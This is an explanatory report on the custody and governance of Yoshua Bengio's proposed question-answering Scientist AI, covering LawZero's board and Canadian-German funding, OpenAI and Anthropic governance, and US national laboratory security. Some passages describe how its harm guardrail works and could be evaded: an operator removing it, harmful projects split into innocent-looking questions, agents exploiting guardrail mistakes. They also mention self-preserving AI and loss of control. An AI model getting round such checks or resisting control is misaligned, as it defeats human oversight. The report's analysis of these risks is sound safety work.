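# Who should control a powerful scientific AI that answers questions but does not act

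## Why would an AI without goals need a custodian?

Scientist AI is a design for an artificial intelligence that estimates what is true and pursues no goals. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, conceived it, and LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit where he is scientific director, is trying to build it. The design belongs to an older family of proposals for oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. The leading AI companies mostly build agents, which plan and act to bring about some outcome. Bengio fears that agents pick up goals nobody gave them. A non-agentic system, which has no goals and takes no actions, would remove that danger if it worked.

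An AI without goals would still give a great deal of power to the people who choose its questions if it could settle hard scientific questions faster than any existing institution. Its custodian is the person or body that holds the system and decides who may use it and what they may ask. Candidates include a nonprofit, a national laboratory, licensed companies and a group of states.

### How the design works

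Today's language models first learn to predict the next word of human text. Developers then train them with reinforcement learning, rewarding outputs that people like or that complete a task. Bengio thinks both stages can give a model hidden goals. A model that imitates human writing may also imitate the human drive to survive, and a model rewarded for results learns to pursue them. Scientist AI would use much the same raw text and the same kinds of neural network, but with a different training objective and a different way of presenting the data.

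The change to the data is a step LawZero calls contextualization, which separates "someone said X" from "X is true". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Flat Earth Society web page. The training data would record that the Society made a certain claim in 2025, with the source and date. The model would then have to estimate the probability that the claim is true while working out why people wrote what they wrote. Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven theorems are entered as facts. Their main use is to teach the model what a factual statement looks like, so that people can later ask questions in that form about subjects like politics or psychology, where almost nothing is verified. The paper explicitly assumes that this lesson will carry over to those subjects.

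The core of the system is the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the answer is 0.05. In the notation of the 2026 paper, the Predictor computes Q(y | x), the probability of statement y in context x. The target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a set of starting assumptions and all the training data. Training scores the Predictor only on a fixed body of past data, never on what happened after somebody acted on an answer, so it does not reward slanting an answer to influence what people do. Bengio compares the Predictor to a climate model, which has no preference about how people use its forecast.

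A guardrail stands between the Predictor and the user. This is a check that withholds an answer when the estimated probability of harm is too high, and it uses the Predictor itself to make the estimate. Before an answer goes out, the surrounding software runs two further queries: how likely is a designated harm H if the answer is released, and how likely is H if it is not? The software withholds the answer when

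logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold) ≥ α,

where logit p is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and α is a threshold that somebody has chosen. In LawZero's worked case a user submits the statement that certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55 percent. It then puts the chance that releasing this figure would cause a designated harm at 30 percent, and the user gets an abstention symbol in place of a number. Suppose the chance of harm would have been 1 percent had the software stayed silent. The log-odds then rise from about −4.6 to about −0.8, an increase of roughly 3.7, and any threshold below that blocks the answer.

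People choose both H and α. Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that the threshold is "a normative choice" for society to make. Until a law or charter gives society a way to make that choice, whoever runs the software makes it.

### What the 2026 paper claims

In their central result, Bengio and colleagues prove that the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. A Predictor is dangerous if its answers, even after passing the guardrail, would raise the odds of H by more than a set limit. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar level of error, and C is the most that training can multiply that share.

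They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many errors that all point the same way. They give the example of a Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 dangerous turns in each user's conversation, or 10,000 mistakes in the same direction. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01 to the power 10,000, or 10 to the power −20,000. They call the one-in-a-hundred figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. They expect C to stay small because training contains no signal that rewards a Predictor for its effects on the world.

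This result is conditional. Nobody can compute C or R directly, and the paper gives only a list of requirements for sorting the data, not a finished algorithm. Experiments could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors at one level of error, but the paper concedes that experiments alone could not certify it.

For custody, the scope of the theorem matters more than its strength. The theorem covers harm that originates in the Predictor. Bengio and his co-authors exclude deliberate misuse, so someone could use an honest Predictor to hurt people without breaking any of their assumptions. They also exclude the possibility that someone rigs the training data or the starting assumptions so that even honest answers push events towards harm. The people assembling the data would be well placed to do this. The abstract also states that the guarantees do not rule out using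 the Predictor as part of an agentic system.

LawZero has at times used broader language in public. Bengio's *Introducing LawZero* lists intentional misuse among the dangers that the organization's research should make less likely. I see no contradiction, because the guardrail can refuse an outsider who asks about toxins but cannot stop an operator who can switch it off.

### Where the goal comes from

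Suppose a laboratory wants a better battery and has a list of 1,000 candidate materials. A programmer writes a short loop that sends the Predictor a statement about each material, such as "a cell made with this material keeps 80 percent of its capacity after 2,000 charges", and stores the probability it returns. The program then sorts the list by probability and prints the top name. If the laboratory can test ten materials a month, testing all 1,000 would take more than eight years. With the sorted list, it can start with the ten most likely to work.

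The goal of finding good batteries comes from the programmer, not the Predictor. The programmer wrote both the statement and the line of code that picks the highest score. A different operator could keep the loop but change the statement, to rank 1,000 compounds by how small a dose kills, or 1,000 messages by how likely each is to keep a certain kind of voter from voting.

Bengio describes the same step in general terms. Once an honest predictor exists, one can ask it how likely an action is to achieve a user's goal, and choose actions based on the answers. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, recalled that critics had once objected to the plan because an oracle seemed too easy to turn into an agent. Bengio now treats that ease as a feature. He wants to build an agent out of the same network and train it jointly with the guardrail, so that the agent does not learn to exploit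 the guardrail's mistakes. Joint training may well address the worry that an AI will slip past its own checks, but it does not stop an operator from writing a private loop that leaves them out. Bengio grants that somebody could "just remove the guardrail".

Even with the guardrail running, a patient operator might split a harmful project into questions that each look innocent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many individually acceptable answers could add up to a larger effect, and leave checking for this to whoever deploys the system.

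### What a custodian controls

Custody of a system like this comes down to five powers:

- Holding the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them has the model, and the guardrail does not come along automatically, since part of it is separate software.
- Running the computers. Weights are useless without hardware, and the hardware may belong to someone else. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for Scientist AI's continued development.
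- Deciding who may ask. The battery programmer and the operator with the list of compounds need exactly the same kind of access.
- Setting the guardrail's threshold, and with it the list of harms. One harm that Bengio and his co-authors suggest for the list is the concentration of economic, computational or political resources in a single actor. A custodian who wanted that outcome could strike it off.
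- Deciding what happens to the findings. The 1,000 battery scores could go into a journal, a patent application or a safe.

One body can hold all five, or a charter can divide them. But anyone with both the weights and the computers can run the model, so a committee with formal control over access and thresholds also needs a practical way to stop the people who operate the computers.

This report also uses fixed terms for three ways custody can go wrong. Weaponization is using the system to build weapons or to dominate other people or states. Capture happens when the custodian comes to serve an owner, funder, government or faction instead of its stated mission. This can happen legally, as when the largest donor starts to pick the research topics. State pressure is a government's use of money, regulation, legal compulsion or force to get access or control. The host state, the country whose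 law and police reach the custodian's staff, offices and computers, is best placed to apply it.

One problem can lead to another. For example, a host state might threaten the custodian's licence, the custodian might then begin to take its questions from a ministry, and the ministry might start asking about weapons. Here the host state is a single point of failure, meaning one person, body or country whose failure would defeat the whole arrangement.

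### How much the operator's power matters

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an oracle that worked exactly as intended would give its operator immense power, possibly enough for a decisive advantage over every rival. He also argued that the operator might hold that power illegitimately or use it for something other than the common good.

Bengio has become more concerned about concentration of power as his confidence in the technical work has grown. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said it is "probably even more likely" than a loss of control to AI. He imagines a small group using advanced AI to watch a population, shape its opinions, find and kill opponents, and build weapons that could destroy countries that resist. He thinks such a regime would be harder to remove than twentieth-century dictatorships, which had no comparable tools.

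Bengio says he ranks unintended loss of control second because he now sees a way to avoid it. That ranking depends on his own design, which nobody has tested at scale, so a reader who doubts the theorem has grounds to rank loss of control first. Bengio declines to give a probability of catastrophe because, he says, there are no scientific data from which to calculate one. Whichever risk ranks first, the case for worrying about custody requires only that a working Predictor be very useful, and it gets stronger the more one believes the design will succeed.

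Publishing the AI's weights instead of appointing a custodian would spread power more widely, but it would also let every recipient remove the model's guardrail. Recipients would include people who want weapons and, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) warns, people who might release a self-preserving AI on purpose. The paper also lists building even smarter AI among the intended uses of Scientist AI, so a published copy could help its holder develop a more dangerous successor.

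No Scientist AI exists at the scale of the leading commercial models. In the interview, Bengio described plans to train small models from scratch, with fewer than 10 billion weights, and to adapt larger existing models, though the adapted models would lack the mathematical guarantee. He said a full-scale model would cost billions and that companies, governments or philanthropists would have to pay for it. Whoever pays will be in a strong position to claim some of the five powers, which is a reason to debate custody before the model is funded.

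The question is therefore partly about plans and partly about models that companies already hold and release in stages. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* described the launch as a "broader release", which implies that a narrower group had access before. GPT-5.6 is not a Scientist AI and has none of the guarantees proposed for one, but OpenAI held the weights and decided who could query it.

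## Can a nonprofit such as LawZero be trusted to hold it?

LawZero is the obvious first candidate to hold a Scientist AI because it is trying to build one. As a nonprofit, it has no owners who could order it to pursue profit. But it has funders, and the largest publicly promised sum comes from two governments.

### How LawZero is set up

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal on 3 June 2025 with a technical team of just over 15 researchers. In the launch announcement, LawZero (2025) said it had chosen to be a nonprofit so that it would be "insulated from market and government pressures", which could compromise safety. Its first donors were philanthropic, including the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technology; Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype; Schmidt Sciences, which the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded; and Open Philanthropy, a large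 grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Mila, a Quebec AI institute that Bengio also founded, incubated the project and stayed on as its operating partner.

LawZero started with about $30 million, according to Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety*. Bengio expected this to pay for the basic research for about 18 months, or until roughly the end of 2026. Axios suggested that larger sums might be hard to find, but Bengio was not worried and mentioned governments as possible backers. In the same interview, he said that nobody should want superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in the hands of one person, one company "or even one government". Since he is open to government money, LawZero's insulation from government would have to come from the terms attached to that money and from the people in charge of LawZero.

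LawZero (2026) named those people in January. Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation, chairs a board of six. The others are Bengio; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and once sat on California's Supreme Court; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; John Rose, who used to run Rolls-Royce; and Valérie Pisano, the chief executive of Mila. A Global Advisory Council began with one member, the former Swedish prime minister Stefan Löfven. The board and the council are jointly responsible for overseeing strategy and keeping LawZero to its mission of developing AI as a global public good. LawZero did not say which decisions, if any, need the council's consent.

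Bengio told Fortune that he expects the board to face hard decisions about whom to collaborate with, how to share the work and how to keep it from becoming "a tool of domination" (Goldman, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*). These decisions affect who holds the model and who can use it, since sharing the work could mean handing over the weights, and a collaborator might expect to put questions to the model.

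LawZero calls its board independent, which is fair for most of the directors. But Bengio is a director of the organization whose research he leads, and Pisano founded and runs an institute that works with LawZero. Bengio is also the only AI researcher of the six, so on a question such as where to set the guardrail's threshold, the others would have to rely on his advice or find their own experts. LawZero also asked the board and council to look after its fundraising and its strategy for obtaining computing power, so the people who might have to refuse a dangerous offer of money are also responsible for finding money.

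Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, makes a related complaint about Bengio's work with the British government. Bengio chaired a report that the government commissioned, joined the advisory board of a research-funding programme and leads a LawZero project that the programme funds. The government also gave notice in April 2025 that it would award Mila a £720,000 contract without competition. Kahl grants that each role may be properly governed on its own, but objects that nobody has been shown to check how the roles fit together. Even if Bengio has behaved impeccably in every role, LawZero depends on him to attract funders, advise governments and set the direction of research, which makes him a possible single point of failure.

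### What nonprofit law settles

A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders, so nobody can sell a stake in it. It may earn more than it spends, but it must use the surplus for its purposes. Canada's Not-for-profit Corporations Act, which governs federally incorporated nonprofits, requires directors to act honestly and in good faith in the corporation's best interests, so a donor cannot lawfully give them orders. The Act also requires a nonprofit that takes substantial donations or government grants to have at least two directors who are not its officers or employees, a requirement LawZero's board would easily meet.

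The nonprofit's members elect the directors and can remove them by a simple majority vote. The act does not require the nonprofit to have many members or independent ones. If the six directors are also the only members, they choose their own successors and answer to nobody else. If the founder is the only member, the founder can replace the whole board. The articles, the nonprofit's founding document, can also create a class of members with the exclusive right to elect certain directors, which would be a lawful way to give a funder a seat.

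LawZero's announcements list its directors but not its members. They also omit the rules for appointing and removing directors and the law under which LawZero is incorporated. A Montreal nonprofit can incorporate under federal or Quebec law. Federal nonprofits have to file their articles and by-laws with the government's corporate registry, so if LawZero is federal, an outsider could check the rules for choosing its board.

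When a federal nonprofit that relies on donations and grants dissolves, whatever remains after it pays its debts must go to "qualified donees", a category in Canadian tax law that includes registered charities and the Canadian government. The weights of a trained model would probably count as property. If LawZero falls under this rule and dissolves because it runs out of money, its directors could lawfully give the model to the Canadian government, unless its articles name a different recipient.

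Most other custody questions fall to the directors' judgment. Suppose LawZero has a working Predictor and a defence ministry offers C$200 million a year to have its questions answered first. The directors could accept in good faith, reasoning that the money would pay for a larger and safer model and that the ministry would otherwise buy from someone less careful. A court would be reluctant to overrule them. LawZero could come to serve its funder this way even if nobody broke the law and no shareholder or director profited. A charter could rule out certain uses of the weights in advance, but nonprofit law does not require such limits.

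### Up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany

The government money came in stages. In February 2026 Canada and Germany signed a joint declaration on technology, and the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) mentioned LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation. The same month Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to become a "meaningful backer". Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* that LawZero was then planning to grow to over 200 staff but could not yet say how much money it wanted.

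On 16 September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million. Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From All In 2026* (2026) puts Canada's share at up to C$150 million and Germany's at up to €100 million. The Polish TVN24 report *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* puts the German share at more than C$160 million, so the C$300 million looks like a rounded total.

LawZero (2026) announced that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing power. Two Canadian companies, Hypertec and 5C, will help build what LawZero calls a sovereign computing infrastructure in Canada. LawZero did not say who will own the machines or who could shut them off. For a custodian, this matters almost as much as the board does, because whoever runs the computers is well placed to copy the weights.

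LawZero published no conditions with the announcement. It mentioned no board seats or rights over the weights for either government, and made no commitment about whether ministries would have access to the model. The words "up to" suggest that part of the money depends on something, perhaps research milestones or yearly budgets, but LawZero did not say what.

The ministers were more open about what they hoped to get. Solomon wants AI that reflects Canada's values and protects its interests, built "on Canadian terms". Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, spoke of domestic capacity and good jobs. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said the project would strengthen technological sovereignty. Ministers often justify spending this way, and none of these remarks is an instruction to LawZero. Still, managing a global public good can require different decisions from managing a national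 asset. If the Predictor helped to find a much cheaper way of making fertilizer, telling everyone would best fit LawZero's mission, but a minister who had funded the project for national advantage might want Canadian and German firms to have it first.

LawZero did not directly explain in its September announcement how this money fits with its claim of insulation. It describes its board as independent, which is a partial answer. Bengio welcomes the funding as a step towards safe AI that also improves both nations' technological sovereignty, which implies that he sees no conflict between the two aims. Having two governments contribute similar amounts also helps. If one threatened to leave, LawZero would stand to lose about half of this money, and the other might make up the loss. But both governments have an interest in sovereign technology and could easily want the same thing from LawZero.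 LawZero will also be subject to both countries' laws, because it will have computers in Canada and an office in Berlin.

LawZero is also not fully insulated from markets. It said that the kind of computing NVIDIA gave it in July would be essential to training core parts of Scientist AI at scale. A donor of chips has no vote on the board, but losing such donations could set back that training.

### OpenAI's nonprofit and its investors

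OpenAI is the main test so far of whether a nonprofit can keep control of very expensive AI. It began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to develop AI to benefit humanity, with no need to earn a return. By 2019 its leaders had concluded they needed billions of dollars for computers and staff, far more than donors were giving.

In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a company that could take investors' money while the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Investors had to accept that the mission came before their returns. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and far more in later years.

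On Friday, 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, as they were legally entitled to do. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Investors pressed for his return over the weekend. On Monday Microsoft said it would hire Altman, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him there. Many of them had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced a deal to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

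The directors lost partly because of money, but also because they gave staff and the public very little evidence for their decision and many employees trusted Altman more. A law firm later reviewed the affair for OpenAI. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the review found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. A better-prepared board might have won. Still, the directors had all the legal power they needed, and their decision lasted less than a week because a rich partner was willing to hire the staff.

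In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to change its structure again. The company would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns, and the nonprofit would receive shares but lose control. OpenAI argued that investors wanted ordinary shares in return for the sums it now had to raise. Former employees and other critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in. An attorney general is a state's chief law officer and can sue to keep a charity's assets devoted to their charitable purpose. Both had authority because OpenAI is based in California and incorporated in Delaware. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control.

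OpenAI completed the change, which it called a recapitalization, on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company, a stake that OpenAI valued at roughly $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The cap on investors' profits disappeared. The Foundation kept these powers, some of them under commitments that OpenAI made to the attorneys general:

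- It appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- Its safety committee can halt the release of a model.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission and leave shareholders' returns aside.

The attorneys general also get advance notice of major changes to the company's governance, and they can go back to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments.

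The nonprofit would probably have lost control without two public officials who could enforce charity law. That is the most encouraging part of the story for anyone who wants a nonprofit custodian, although it means the nonprofit relied on government, one of the bodies it might need protection from. The remaining weakness is that nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the recapitalization closed, so on most questions they supervise themselves. If they dismissed a chief executive again, employees and investors would have even more money at stake than in 2023.

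### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, a rival company that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is a public benefit corporation with investors. It tried to give financially disinterested people some control without using a nonprofit. In September 2023 it described a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the company's directors, and that number was to rise in stages to a majority within four years.

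Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is further from daily decisions than OpenAI's nonprofit board was in 2023. Its trustees pick directors, who supervise the managers who decide who may use a model. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defended this provision as a failsafe for an experimental design. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, objected in 2024 that Anthropic had not published how large the supermajority must be, so outsiders could not tell how secure the trustees' powers were.

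LawZero has no shareholders who could override a trust. It could adopt the other part of the idea, a separate group whose only job is to appoint and dismiss directors. The Global Advisory Council might be a natural choice to hold that power. It already has members of the right standing, since LawZero now lists Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand, alongside Löfven among its advisers and directors. LawZero has not announced that the council has any such power.

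### Does the need for computing money defeat nonprofit control?

A nonprofit with a weak Predictor has little worth capturing. The risk of capture grows when it tries to build a strong one. Bengio wants Scientist AI to act as a guardrail for other companies' agents and thinks it must be at least as smart as the agents it checks, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*.

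As Bengio has said, a full-scale model would cost billions. C$300 million is less than a third of even one billion US dollars, so LawZero will have to raise more money, and other companies' agents will keep improving while it does. Whoever can provide that money will be able to ask for a board seat, a copy of the weights or first use of the model. If LawZero refuses, it may be left with a sound theory and a model too weak to check anything. If an AI company pays, it may end up holding the weights itself, and LawZero's by-laws would then matter little.

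OpenAI's history fits this argument. Its leaders changed the structure in 2019 and tried to change it again in 2024, and both times they said the cost of staying at the frontier left them no choice. Bengio told Fortune that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good, and that competition pushes them towards seeing their own work as inherently beneficial. He calls this motivated cognition, the habit people have of shutting out thoughts that threaten their self-image. Goldman reports that Bengio recognizes it in his own past. LawZero's staff have good reasons to think the world needs their model, so they are prone to it too. A director who believes that only LawZero can build safe AI will find it very hard to turn down the money to build it.

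A defender of LawZero can reply that OpenAI's trouble came from the kind of money it took. Investors had bought a claim on future profits, and both they and employees with shares stood to lose whenever the board put caution first. Fewer of OpenAI's staff might have threatened to leave in November 2023 if a share sale had not been at stake. LawZero has no shares to sell. A government grant does not need to earn a return, and LawZero's researchers would not get rich if the board abandoned the mission.

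The Allen Institute for AI offers some precedent for running an AI lab without investors. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up the Seattle nonprofit in 2014, and it has built language models for years on philanthropic money. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA promised it a combined $152 million. But the institute's models have been smaller than the leading companies' and it publishes their weights, so it has never had to guard something that a government or a company badly wanted.

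The defender's reply addresses only the profit motive. Governments may instead want weapons, jobs at home or an answer before a rival gets it, and grant renewals give them a regular occasion to ask. The ministers who signed in September will also eventually leave office, and their successors may care less about safety. Loyalty could also lead staff to side with a leader against the board, as shares helped to do at OpenAI. BetaKit notes that many of LawZero's researchers have connections to Mila, Bengio's institute. If the board overruled him on a serious matter, the researchers might side with him, leaving the board in much the same position as OpenAI's directors.

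The pessimists have not proved their case either. They rely heavily on one organization, whose directors handled their one big decision badly. Nobody has properly tested the argument with a nonprofit that has no investors, a board prepared for conflict, and enough public money, promised years ahead, to train a leading model. LawZero could come close, but its current funding is too small and the terms of that funding are unknown.

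Publishing two sets of documents would settle part of the dispute. The articles and by-laws would show who can remove LawZero's directors and who gets the model's weights if LawZero closes. The funding agreements would show whether Canada or Germany can stop paying when LawZero refuses a request. Good agreements would fix the payments several years in advance and let both governments use the model only under rules that apply to everyone. Even then, both governments could change the laws for any laboratory on their territory, which is one reason why Bengio himself suggested in 2023 that a network of laboratories in several countries should do this work.

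## Could a government's national laboratories hold it?

A government that pays for a Predictor could keep it in one of its own laboratories. The United States has the most experience with this kind of custody. Its Department of Energy oversees 17 national laboratories, which have some of the world's fastest computers and have guarded nuclear secrets since the Second World War. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, also design nuclear weapons.

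### How the laboratories work

Sixteen of the 17 laboratories follow a model called government-owned, contractor-operated. The government owns the site and equipment, sets the mission and provides the money, while a contractor employs the scientists and manages the work. This lets a laboratory hire and pay people more freely than a government department can. The model dates from the Second World War, when the University of California agreed to run Los Alamos for the army. Triad National Security runs Los Alamos today. Two university systems and the research organization Battelle set up the company for that purpose.

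The government can change the contractor without moving the laboratory. In 2006, after a series of security and management scandals, a consortium took over Los Alamos from the University of California, which stayed on as a member. Triad replaced the consortium in 2018. Most of the scientists and all of the machines stayed. If Los Alamos held a Predictor, the government could dismiss an operator for carelessness, or for refusing to answer a ministry's questions, and keep the weights in place.

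Anyone who works with nuclear weapons secrets needs a security clearance, which the department grants after investigators check their finances, foreign contacts and criminal record. Even then, people may see only what their job requires. The most sensitive weapons data fall into numbered "Sigma" categories that need separate permission, including one that covers the devices that stop an unauthorized person from setting off a weapon.

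Compartments like these are hard to maintain inside an AI model, because training blends everything into one set of weights. The three weapons laboratories faced a version of this problem with a joint prototype, described in Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*. Each laboratory trained the model on its own data and sent only the updated weights to the other two, and software averaged the three sets. The finished model had learned from all three laboratories' data, even though none of them had shared its files. Somebody therefore has to control what each person can ask the model, as well as which files each person can read.

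The Department of Energy does open science as well as weapons work. The National Nuclear Security Administration, a partly independent agency inside the department, oversees the three weapons laboratories. Ten others belong to the department's Office of Science and do mostly unclassified research, much of it with visiting scientists. One of the ten is Argonne, near Chicago. *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community* (Jamison, 2026) reports that Argonne launched a service in May that lets researchers at several laboratories run AI models, including some that Google, Meta and OpenAI have released publicly. An open laboratory like Argonne would suit the Predictor's scientific purpose better, but the weapons laboratories have stronger security.

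### The state monopoly of 1946

Congress faced a similar question after Hiroshima, when it had to decide who should control a technology that could produce both electricity and bombs. An early bill would have given military officers a large role, and many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned against it. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, gave control to an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians appointed by the president with the Senate's consent.

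The Act made the Commission the sole owner of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and of nearly all the plants able to produce it. The Commission also took over Los Alamos and the army's other atomic laboratories. The Act placed atomic information under special secrecy rules.

The same approach to AI would make the state the only lawful owner of any Predictor above a certain strength. But in 1946 the US government already owned the only plants that mattered. Private companies own today's leading AI models, so a state that wanted a monopoly would first have to take over those models or forbid them. AI models are also files, which are much easier to copy than plutonium is to produce.

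The Commission had to both promote atomic energy and regulate its safety, and critics came to think that it put much more effort into promotion. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a separate agency. The laboratories passed to the new Department of Energy in 1977.

### What the laboratories already do with frontier AI

On 24 November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. He compared the programme to the wartime atomic bomb project. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for a single platform that joins the national laboratories' supercomputers to the government's scientific data and to AI models trained on that data.

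Trump's order gives most of the powers of custody to people he can dismiss. The energy secretary runs the platform, sets the rules for vetting its users and decides who will own the discoveries. The president's science adviser provides general leadership and keeps the work "aligned with national objectives". The secretary must report to the president every year. The order requires no report to Congress, creates no outside board and, under its last section, gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

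The order also calls for AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research, and for a review of robotic laboratories that AI could direct. If the government added a Predictor to this platform, engineers would probably connect it to those agents. Bengio and his colleagues' theorem does not cover the combined system.

Genesis grew quickly in its first year. In July 2026 the government selected 278 projects, with universities leading 168, national laboratories 87 and companies 19, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest is a $60 million effort to build nuclear power plants faster and run them more cheaply. Another round in October brought the total to 297. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and companies another $2.5 billion, much of it in computing time and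 access to models, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

Los Alamos had by then gone further and accepted a company's model weights. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer built around 2,560 of NVIDIA's AI chips. That May an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases holding the weights of o3, then the company's newest reasoning model, according to Joshua Keating's Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. By August Venado was on a classified network. Scientists from all three weapons laboratories now use it to study subjects such as how plutonium ages (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

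OpenAI kept its own copy of o3 and went on selling access to it, so a spy could try to break into OpenAI and avoid the security around the Los Alamos copy. OpenAI also kept a role at Los Alamos. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would review some of the uses and advise on safety.

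No national laboratory has built a model as good as the leading companies' best. Aric Hagberg, who leads computational sciences at Los Alamos, told Keating that on AI "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here". If a laboratory held a Predictor, LawZero or a company would probably have trained it, and the laboratory would need to make sure the builder kept no copy.

### What a laboratory could offer

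A weapons laboratory already has fences, armed guards and computers with no connection to the internet. The government has vetted its staff, and they can go to prison for leaking. Congress's auditors can inspect the laboratory and publish much of what they find, which nobody can currently do at LawZero. The laboratory also has no investors who want a return. Weapons laboratories have experience with slow work, too. Since the last US nuclear test explosion in 1992, they have spent decades learning to check the weapons by simulation.

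Congress votes on funding for Genesis every year, but Darío Gil, the energy under secretary who runs the programme, told FedScoop that it would take a decade. Both chambers rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate committee proposed a ceiling of about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Gil also disputes reports that his office is diverting money from other research to Genesis, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. A Predictor in a national laboratory would face the same yearly vote, so it would have to stay useful to whoever was writing the budget, though its funding would not depend on a donor.

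### How well do the laboratories keep secrets?

The national laboratories' record on secrecy is worse than their guards and clearances suggest. In early 1999 Americans learned that China had probably obtained secret information about US warheads, and suspicion fell on the weapons laboratories. President Clinton asked his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to investigate. Its Special Investigative Panel, led by former senator Warren Rudman, reported in June that the Department of Energy had for two decades embodied "science at its best and security of secrets at its worst".

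Rudman's panel found that the laboratories' computer networks were still "riddled with vulnerabilities" months into the scandal, and that middle managers across the department were carrying on with "business as usual", according to Nextgov's *Cybersecurity holes persist at DOE labs, study finds* (1999). Congress's auditors had been pointing out weak security at the department for 20 years, as they reminded Congress that April in GAO's *Department of Energy* (1999), but nobody had made the department act on their findings.

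One case from that year is relevant to the custody of weights. Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist with a full clearance, had copied large files of weapons-simulation code from the classified network to an unsecured one and then to portable tapes. Prosecutors never charged him with giving the files to anyone. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling defence information. The judge apologized to him for how the government had treated him. The laboratory did not notice the copying for years, and the government then overreacted. Copying a model could be even easier. A Predictor with 10 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 20 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

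The panel blamed the department's structure and wanted separate management for the weapons laboratories. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson publicly rejected the idea of a new agency (Los Angeles Times, 1999). Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration anyway that autumn and limited the secretary's control over it.

The failures continued under the new agency. In July 2012 three peace protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences of the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee, which the agency oversees, and reached the outside of the building that stores its highly enriched uranium. They passed several layers of protection that mostly did not work in practice, though they did not enter the building and took nothing.

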